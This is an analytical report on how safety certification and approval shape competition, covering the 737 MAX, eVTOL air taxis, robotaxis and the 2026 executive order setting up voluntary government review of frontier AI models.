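Originally this made little difference, because safety standards barely changed from one aircraft to the next. From the early 1940s, technology and standards changed quickly, and a maker that needed a new certificate for a large modification could face very different rules from those its original aircraft had met. The FAA's predecessor therefore required a new certificate only for quite extensive changes. Makers responded by designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly modifying old ones. The FAA (2000) cited this trend as the reason for a stricter rule,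 which holds changed aircraft to current standards. The rule exempts areas that the change does not affect, and cases where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

The Boeing 737, first certified in 1967, has benefited most. In July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft of the Airbus A320 family, many with new, more efficient engines, and the next month Boeing launched a re-engined 737, the MAX. Analysts put the cost of the redesign at $2 billion to $3 billion, perhaps a quarter of the cost of developing a new aircraft. Boeing applied for the amended certificate in 2012 and received it in 2017.

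One exemption gives an idea of what the 737's old certificate was worth. Newer standards require a cockpit system that sorts warnings by urgency. Boeing told the FAA that fitting it to the 737 would cost more than $10 billion, including training for airlines' pilots, and the FAA let the MAX keep the older arrangement. Boeing had an interest in giving a high figure, but a newcomer designing the same aircraft would have had to include the system from the start.

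The advantage was greatest if 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training. But the MAX's larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed it down again. The software relied on a single sensor, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at each activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and important FAA staff did not learn of the change.

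In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS in both crashes, which killed 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who act on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The US House committee that investigated the accidents concluded that Boeing's delegated staff faced conflicts of interest and that some had failed to pass on concerns about MCAS.

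The FAA delegates checks to the maker's engineers because they know the aircraft best and because it could not hire enough people to repeat their work. But in the MAX's case, the people doing the checks worked for a company that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if they found that pilots needed more training. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Delegation also favours incumbents, because delegated checks are faster and a company needs a long record with the FAA before the FAA will delegate checks to it.

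The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, not counting lost orders. This was several times what it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Airbus benefited rather than any new company, because it was the only other company with a certified aircraft of that size and factories able to build hundreds a year.

Congress tightened the rules for changed designs in December 2020. An applicant for an amended certificate must now disclose all new systems and intended changes in one document at the start, according to the law's text as reprinted by CustomsMobile. Foreign authorities also became less willing to rely on the FAA's findings. Boeing's experience since then suggests that its old certificates help it less than they once did. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* lists the 737 Max 7, the 737 Max 10 and the 777X as long-delayed Boeing models, and all three are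 changes to approved designs. The 777X first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 Boeing moved its first delivery to 2027. Engineering faults caused part of the delay. The FAA now plans to write fewer special conditions and exemptions, which it expects will cut the time and cost of certifying both new and changed aircraft.

Entrants can also benefit from modifying an approved design. Any company may apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers a modification to an aircraft that someone else designed. Two companies that could not have afforded to compete with Cessna on airframes are modifying existing aircraft instead. Reliable Robotics, a start-up, is fitting its automatic flight system to the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft with decades of service, so it only has to prove that the system and the way it operates are safe. Ampaire is adding hybrid-electric engines to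 regional aircraft.

### Air taxis: four companies and almost no sales

Air taxi companies usually have no older aircraft to modify. They are developing eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically and cruise on wings or rotors, for trips of a few dozen kilometres. Nearly all of their sales must wait for certification, and most of these companies began with no other product.

| | Lilium | Volocopter | Joby | Archer |
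|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and founding year | Germany, 2015 | Germany, 2011 | United States, 2009 | United States, 2018 |
| Main backers | Tencent, Atomico, Honeywell | Mercedes-Benz, Geely, NEOM | Toyota, Delta, Uber | Stellantis, United Airlines, Boeing |
| Money | About $1.5 billion raised | More than €500 million raised | $2.2 billion left in September 2026 | About $1.6 billion left in June 2026 |
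| Recent spending | None | None | About $400 million per half-year | About $215 million per quarter |
| Outcome | Insolvent in October 2024 | Insolvent in December 2024 | Fourth of five FAA stages | Third of four FAA phases complete |

Lilium designed a jet with dozens of small electric fans. Bavaria agreed to guarantee half of a €100 million loan to the company, but in October 2024 the German federal government refused to guarantee the other half, and Lilium ran out of cash within weeks. A rescue by private investors failed in early 2025, and Archer later bought Lilium's patents. Lilium had not yet flown with a person on board, so most of its time without sales had gone to development, and its failure is weak evidence about the effects of certification.

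Volocopter had flown small multi-rotor aircraft with pilots aboard since 2011 and was well into EASA's process when its money ran out. It had hoped to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but managed only demonstration flights. The Chinese-owned aircraft maker Diamond bought the business in 2025 for a small fraction of what investors had put in. Volocopter's failure fits better than Lilium's with the argument that validation closes entrants down, but its aircraft had room for only one passenger beside the pilot, so investors may have doubted that it would make money even with a certificate.

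Joby has come furthest with the FAA. By the end of October 2026, it had finished three of the agency's five stages and 83% of its own work on the fourth, and the FAA had finished 78% of its share, according to Moadel's *Joby Gains 4% on Revenue Beat and Raised Outlook* (2026). Work on the later stages overlaps, and Joby began powering up the first aircraft for the FAA's flight tests in November 2025, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Reports Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025). A year later, those tests had not started. The FAA's pilots will train in the first half of 2027, and their tests usually take six to 18 months, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). If the tests begin in mid-2027, the certificate would come between about the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

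Archer completed the design-agreement phases in 2026, and Airways calls proving compliance the harder task. Archer's aircraft, Midnight, has not yet switched from hovering to flying on its wings with a pilot on board. Joby's aircraft did so in April 2025. Archer is therefore still finishing the product while it waits for approval. Counting from that flight, Joby's validation period will last at least two and a half years, while Archer's has hardly begun.

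Air taxi launch and certification dates have slipped repeatedly. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that Uber's air taxi division expected to begin services in 2023. Joby bought the division and aimed for 2024, and makers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026. At the end of 2026, no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate. *U.K. Air Taxi Leader Delays Certification to 2029* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Britain's Vertical Aerospace now expects approval in 2029 instead of 2025.

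For a company without sales, each delay in certification means raising more money. Joby spends about $800 million a year, part of it on factories and new projects, so three more years at that rate would cost $2.4 billion. Its cash would last until about the middle of 2029. Archer's would last until about the spring of 2028 at its spring 2026 rate of spending. Both companies will probably still be waiting for certification, or have only just started selling, when their cash runs low.

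The survivors differ from the insolvent companies mainly in their access to capital. All but Volocopter went public in 2021 by merging with listed shell companies, when investors were paying high prices for such firms. The American companies could keep selling shares through 2024 and 2025, and Toyota committed almost $900 million to Joby in total. The German companies needed new money in 2024 and found no state or industrial partner willing to provide it. Their regulator may have mattered too, since EASA holds air taxis that carry passengers over cities to the same failure rate as airliners, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But neither company got far enough to show whether that standard would have stopped it.

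### Buying revenue, and selling a stake to an incumbent

Joby and Archer have both bought businesses that already earn money. Joby acquired the passenger service of Blade, a helicopter operator, in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 Joby took in $55 million, mostly from Blade, and lost $212 million even after a one-off accounting gain of almost $50 million. Archer lost $274.6 million on revenue of $5.1 million in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026).

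On 1 December 2026 Archer completed its purchase of three Boeing businesses. One of them, Insitu, is a profitable military drone maker with annual revenue of more than $200 million, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). That revenue will not pay for certification, which costs several times as much each year. But owning Insitu could make Archer easier to finance, because a lender can value a drone business that has customers.

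Boeing received about 155.3 million Archer shares, close to 20% of the company (Browning, 2026, *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid*). The shares were worth $972 million when the companies announced the deal in August and $545 million when it closed. A start-up that has to pay with its own shares can buy less whenever investors lose patience, and certification delays are one reason they do.

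The businesses Boeing handed over included Wisk, its own air taxi developer, which aimed to certify a pilotless four-passenger aircraft before the end of the decade. Boeing had enough income to fund a long wait but left that cost to Archer's shareholders, though it keeps a seat on the board and the right to use Wisk's self-flying technology in its own aircraft. Airbus had paused its air taxi project in January 2025, saying that batteries were not good enough. Incumbents can afford to wait, but a small market of uncertain value gives them little reason to. If air taxis succeed, Boeing can raise its stake through warrants to buy 64.5 million more shares at $13 and $17.88, well above the December price of $3.51.

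### Rules that changed midway

Joby applied for FAA certification in 2018 and agreed its certification rules in 2020, under which its aircraft would be treated as a small aeroplane with special conditions for vertical flight. In May 2022 the FAA decided instead to certify winged air taxis as a special class. For such aircraft, federal regulations (eCFR) let the agency combine suitable parts of existing standards or write criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA published the final criteria for Joby in March 2024 and for Archer that May. The change also required rules for pilots and operators, which followed in October 2024.

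Companies went on testing in the meantime, and Joby said that most of its agreed requirements had carried over. The change probably set them back less than the slipped dates suggest. Archer has yet to complete a piloted transition, but that is an engineering problem and not a result of the rule change. Still, investors had to fund the companies for more than two years without knowing what the final rulebook would contain.

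Because the FAA writes criteria for one aircraft at a time, air taxis also follow a pattern seen in medical devices, where the first product of a kind waits longest and its competitors learn from it. Joby has paid to find out what the FAA requires of a winged air taxi, and later applicants can read the published criteria.

Some start-ups avoided this by choosing aircraft that fit the existing rules. Beta Technologies, a Vermont company, is certifying its CX300, an electric aeroplane that uses a runway, before its vertical take-off version. Electra is certifying a nine-passenger aeroplane with a very short take-off run under the existing rules for small aeroplanes. Like the drug companies that pick diseases with short trials, these start-ups accept a less novel product in return for a more predictable wait.

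Regulators can disrupt a company's plans as much by becoming more cautious as by changing the rules. In October 2023 China certified a pilotless two-seat air taxi made by EHang, the first in the world. Moadel reports that EHang withdrew its revenue forecast in August 2026 because an accident involving a piloted aircraft in June had made Chinese regulators more cautious about approving passenger flights.

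### Flying before certification

Older US rules already allowed some early use, but on terms that favor incumbents. A provisional type certificate lets airlines train crews and try out a new airliner while the FAA is still testing it. One version requires the applicant to hold a US type certificate for another aircraft in the same category, so a company's first airliner does not qualify.

The eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which the US government set up in 2025, is open to newcomers. In March 2026 the FAA chose eight projects led by state and local bodies from more than 30 proposals. Participants may fly commercially before they have a type certificate (AIN, *FAA eVTOL Integration Pilot Program Flips the Script on AAM Certification*, 2026). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the test is an "acceptable level of safety", which the FAA can adjust to the aircraft, the type of operation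 and the region. The flights may continue for three years, and the agency will use data from them to write permanent rules.

Cargo and medical flights came first, because an accident would harm fewer people. Beta began in July 2026, when two of its CX300s relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Nobody bought an air taxi ticket that year. Joby may carry paying passengers under the programme only after the FAA's test pilots have started flying its aircraft, and after "substantial" testing, according to its policy chief. The FAA pilots' tests take six to 18 months, so the programme can bring passenger sales forward by less than that.

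The sales would also be small. Joby had 17 aircraft in production in late 2026. If each made ten flights a day with three passengers paying $150, the fleet would take in about $28 million a year, 3% or 4% of what the company spends. The programme helps a start-up more by letting it collect evidence and show investors that the aircraft works. Ryan (2026) notes in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that routine service still requires full certification.

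Archer is using a different permit, a market survey certificate, which allows a maker to demonstrate an aircraft to possible customers. The certificate it received in November 2026 covers only runway take-offs and landings. Its Midnight aircraft must complete its piloted transition and 50 more hours of test flights before Archer can apply to demonstrate vertical flight. Archer may earn its first fares abroad, because the United Arab Emirates is considering Midnight for a restricted type certificate that would allow limited commercial service.

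Limited approvals shorten the time without income, but they also let the authority influence which entrants get that help. Beta takes part in seven of the eight American projects, Joby in five and Archer in three. A manufacturer that no state chose as a partner must finance the whole wait and later meet rules that the FAA based on its competitors' flights.

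## Self-driving cars: proving safety by miles driven

An airliner needs a type certificate before it can carry ticketed passengers, but no US agency has to approve a self-driving car's driving in the same way. Yet companies have taken a decade or more to go from a first prototype to a paid driverless ride, and most that tried have given up. Self-driving cars show that validation can take many years and drive out many companies even when statute requires little of it.

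### How many miles are enough

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous as that. If λ is the number of deaths per mile, the fleet's chance of driving n miles without a death is

e^(−λn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers, a company needs this chance to fall to 5%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for a clean record. That happens when λn is about 3:

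n ≈ 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. One death during testing would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 580 million.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's lower one, the number of miles is

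n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing the test if it really is that much safer. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for two events that are more common.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the fleet has no such event at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
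| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5%, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

A much safer car needs far fewer miles to prove its safety. A car that prevented 80% of deaths would have about an 87% chance of passing after 580 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's formula works poorly when the expected number of deaths is this small, so the 87% was calculated directly from the possible outcomes.

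Miles also cost money. At 25 miles an hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour (an illustrative figure), wages come to $330 million, or about $13 billion for 11 billion miles. A company that already carries paying passengers without a driver collects the same evidence from its ordinary trips. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the first 275 million miles in six weeks. Kalra argued that wide use would therefore be the real test, and that standards could be strict enough to prevent that test from ever happening.

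### What Waymo's record proves

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. By June 2026, 17 years after the project began, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. The total had passed 220 million in March, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive Kalra and Paddock's minimum and about 55 years to drive 11 billion miles.

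The total is just short of 275 million, but that minimum assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, killing him. Nobody would blame the Waymo for the first death, but human drivers' totals also include people who were hit through no fault of their own. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was struck or struck something, whoever was at fault, and says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

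Waymo does have enough miles to compare injuries. Its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common. The human figures include a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of the total. If that estimate is too high, the 82% is too high as well, but without any correction the reduction would still be about 74%.

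An independent study found a smaller advantage on a broader measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in only one of the four cities, Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026 and count only injury crashes, show an 84% reduction.

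The arithmetic has two weaknesses that more miles will not fix. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, and a strict tester would start counting again after each major change. The formula also treats every mile as an independent trial, although all the cars run much the same software and can fail together. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo had little experience of a blackout on that scale, despite all the miles it had driven.

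### Who gives permission

US car makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for brakes, airbags and other equipment. It can investigate and force a recall after a car goes on sale, but it does not test cars beforehand. Its standards do not cover how well a computer drives, so a company that adds sensors to an ordinary car needs no federal approval for the car's automated driving. The states decide whether the car may use their roads without a driver.

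California has the most elaborate system, with two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, then for "deployment", which means offering the car to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. In February 2022 it let Waymo and Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors (GM), collect fares with a safety driver aboard (California Public Utilities Commission, 2022). A company can therefore earn some revenue before it has all its permits, although a ride with an employee in the car costs at least as much to provide as an ordinary taxi ride.

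The California Public Utilities Commission's reviews of driverless fares took months. The dates below come from its *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* and *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Application | Filed | Approved | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first driverless fares | November 2021 | June 2022 | 7 months |
| Waymo, first driverless fares | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
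| Waymo, parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| Waymo, San José and nearby areas | March 2025 | May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Waymo, more of the state and a new vehicle | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6½ months |

The waits don't include the DMV's reviews, which come first. A first application needs a vote of the commissioners, but expansions can go faster because the commission's staff only check them against rules the commission has already settled. This helps companies already in service, though not always by much, as the last row shows.

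Established competitors have tried to use these reviews to stop rivals from expanding. San Diego's public transport operator and its taxi committee objected to Waymo's 2026 expansion, partly because it would take business from taxis. The staff dismissed both protests because harm to competitors is not a valid ground for objecting.

In April 2026 California added a requirement that light vehicles complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deployment. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Ten cars driving 200 miles a day would finish each stage in 25 days. Kalra and Paddock's minimum mileage for deaths is 5,500 times as long as one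 stage. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, so 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence of safety even for minor collisions. Nearly all the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case, which the company writes.

### Why companies wait anyway

When a computer drives, its maker takes on most of the legal responsibility a human driver would have had. A company that starts too early risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and one bad crash can end its programme. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which had hardly any rules for self-driving cars. Uber stopped testing for months, and in December 2020 it gave its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up, along with a $400 million investment.

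The public is also wary. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a poll in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. In San Francisco, where people see the cars every day, 72.5% of passengers said they trusted them, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers.

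In the same national poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. A campaign group that wants such requirements commissioned the poll, so the figure may be too high. But it fits the argument that an official test can help an unknown company, since no newcomer can have a record as long as Waymo's.

### How the field thinned

As many as 58 companies at one time held California permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver. That number had fallen to 30 by March 2025 and 26 by October 2026, according to California DMV lists. Between those two dates, eleven names disappeared from the list and seven were added, though a new name is not always a new company. Few companies left because the state forced them out. By June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise.

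Argo AI closed without any such action. Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up in 2017, and Volkswagen later agreed to put in $2.6 billion, including its own self-driving unit. In May 2022 Argo began driving without safety drivers in Miami and Austin, where state law did not require a permit. Its owners shut it down that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Ford moved its effort to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

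Cruise got much further. GM bought it in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV then persuaded the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits that month, after concluding that the company had misrepresented the crash.

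Cruise recalled its whole US fleet and never returned to driverless service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. If GM spent its $10 billion evenly over time and wanted an 8% return, the capitalised cost had reached about $14.5 billion by then.

Amazon bought Zoox, a start-up that was running short of money, for more than $1 billion in 2020. That September Zoox became the fourth company with a permit to test in California without a driver, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020). Zoox had designed its own vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, so it could not certify it under federal standards that assume a human driver. In August 2025 NHTSA let it demonstrate the vehicle, and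 Zoox gave the public free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. It could not charge for them until July 2026, when NHTSA granted a commercial exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). In this case a federal rule did delay revenue by about a year, for a company that had chosen an unusual design.

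Tesla avoided most of the wait by selling cars that still need a driver. Its customers pay for software that steers and brakes while they supervise, so they bear the cost of the test miles and remain responsible for the driving. Those miles are weaker evidence of safety without a driver, because they measure the software and a supervising human together. Tesla started a paid taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. In California it holds only the permit for testing with a safety driver, and it took no steps in 2025 to obtain another, according to MarkLines' *Tesla not taking steps toward driverless vehicle permits in California*.

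Chinese companies built their services mainly at home, where city governments issue permits in stages. Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, and Pony.ai and WeRide run services in several other cities. Pony.ai also tested in California until one of its cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. Less than three seconds before the crash, a rounding error had made the software misjudge the car's location and switch itself off. Pony.ai fixed the error at once, but the DMV withdrew its driverless permit and the company later concentrated on China. A bigger obstacle now is a US Commerce Department rule, issued in January 2025 on national-security grounds, that bars the sale of cars with Chinese automated-driving software starting with the 2027 model year.

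At the end of 2026, the public could hail a car with no driver or safety operator from about six companies, not counting a few small shuttle services. Waymo, Zoox and, on a limited scale, Tesla operated in the United States, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operated mostly in China. The Chinese and American companies hardly competed with each other, so passengers in either country had about three to choose from, and those in most US cities had one or none.

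The next American entrant may be Nuro, which started with delivery robots. In 2026 it received permission to test passenger service in California with nearly 100 Lucid electric cars, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Uber plans to buy the cars and supply the customers. As in the drug industry, a smaller company develops the difficult technology and a larger one with established sales pays for much of the rest.

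### Testing after the launch

Waymo extended its service to freeways in November 2025. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because it had too few freeway miles for a reliable comparison.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California DMV had seen similar incidents in May. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in the construction zones and that its cars had hit nothing there.

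The ban applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was its second such halt of the year. The ban has no set end date and lasts until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

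The DMV acted on near misses, which regulators can learn from without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. California's 2026 rules also require companies to report hard braking during tests, system failures, and cars that get stuck in traffic. All of these events happen far more often than deaths, but nobody has established how well they predict deaths.

Waymo lost much less than Cruise had. In 2023 the DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit, so its penalty left Cruise without any driverless service in California. Under the 2026 rules the DMV can limit the roads, hours, weather or number of cars, so Waymo kept its city service and the income from it. A regulator that can impose small penalties probably penalizes companies more often, but a company with a single product can survive several partial restrictions more easily than one total ban.

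### Rules, money or technology

Waymo's timeline is the best evidence that California's rules did not cause most of the wait. The company had something like a working product by October 2015, when a blind man rode alone in one of its cars in Austin. It took another five years to open a paid driverless service to the general public, in the Phoenix area in October 2020, even though Arizona required almost no approval. California allowed the same thing nearly three years later, in August 2023, after the commission had reviewed Waymo's application for eight months. The rules did not cause all of that three-year gap, because Waymo did not apply until December 2022 and its system was still learning to handle San Francisco's harder streets.

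The lightly regulated states have had roughly the same few operators as the stricter ones, which suggests that permits were not what kept companies out. California, the strictest state, accounts for 55% of Waymo's driverless miles.

The companies that survived had access to more money than the start-ups that failed. All three American survivors are large businesses with other income or belong to one, and in February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, most of it from Alphabet. An independent start-up, which pays more for capital, could hardly have financed the eleven years from Waymo's first tests to its Phoenix launch. GM could also have kept funding Cruise, and Ford Argo, but both stopped because they no longer expected the return to justify the cost.

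The firms that left had some reason to, because the market was still small. Waymo carried about a million trips in California in September 2025. At a round figure of $20 a trip, that rate would come to $240 million a year, less than a quarter of what GM saved annually by leaving. When sales are this small compared with the sunk cost, the market in the entry model supports very few firms, with or without a regulator. Investors in the remaining firms were betting that the market would grow much larger.

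Technology best explains why Waymo lasted and Cruise did not. Both had billions of dollars and worked in the same city under the same two agencies, but Cruise's car failed to recognise that a person was underneath it. Regulation still determined what happened next, because a company with no permit in its main market is hard to keep funding, and Cruise's lack of candour made its permit harder to win back. There are too few companies to say how much each cause contributed, but slow and expensive engineering did more than the permits to reduce the number of companies.

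A law that required statistical proof could easily reverse that, depending on what it measured. Suppose a newcomer had 100 cars running day and night, and they caused 80% fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers would. To have an 87% chance of proving that its cars are safer, it would need 26 years if the law measured deaths, but about 8 million miles, or four and a half months, if it measured injuries. A test based on injuries would let a good newcomer in quickly, but a fleet could pass it and still have a rare fault that kills many people at once.

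## Frontier AI: the government reviews and laws in force in 2026

Developers of AI models face fewer legal hurdles before the first sale than robotaxi companies do. In 2026 neither US nor EU law required a developer to win approval before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The US government offered a voluntary review in which officials tested models before release. But in June the government used export controls to take two models off the market, which made some observers doubt that the review was really voluntary.

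### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government and civilian computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3 deals with new models:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations.
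2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
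4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

Coverage depends on what a model can do, not on company size or training cost, so a start-up with a very capable model would be covered even if a giant company with a weaker one was not. Drug and aircraft makers can read the rules they have to meet, but the start-up cannot look up the standard, so it would find it harder to plan.

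The order also provides that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but not under other laws, as Anthropic found ten days later.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the 30-day period runs until developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it the same way. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and several other summaries instead describe the period as running until public release.

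Partners normally get a model before the public does, and the order doesn't specify how long before. A participating developer could therefore wait more than 30 days before selling to everyone, but if the partners pay, it could start earning money from the model as soon as the government's period ends.

An earlier draft would have given the government much longer, up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Industry representatives argued that the 90-day period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and some reportedly wanted only 14 days.

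The table shows what each version would cost a developer that had already spent $1 billion on a model when the review began, measured as the return its investors forgo during the wait.

| Length of review | Capital at 8% | Capital at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $3.1m | $7.7m |
| 30 days | $6.6m | $16.6m |
| 90 days | $19.9m | $50.6m |

Even for a start-up that pays 20% for capital, a 30-day review adds less than 2% to the cost of the model. That is about $10 million more than the review would cost an established company. By this measure, a review of one to three months does very little to keep entrants out, unlike the eight-year waits in the drug industry.

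The lost time could matter more than the cost of capital, because models go out of date quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and had replaced it as its newest model by early September. A 30-day wait is about half of that period. How much a developer would lose depends on its rivals. If they all go through the same review, nobody falls behind, but if a close competitor doesn't take part, the developer loses a month relative to that competitor.

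The review may also overlap with tests the developer would have run anyway. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A company that plans for the review early could lose little or no time.

### June 2026: two models withdrawn and a third held back

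On 12 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a government directive. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the company described it as an export-control order to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

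| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce Department lets a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 |

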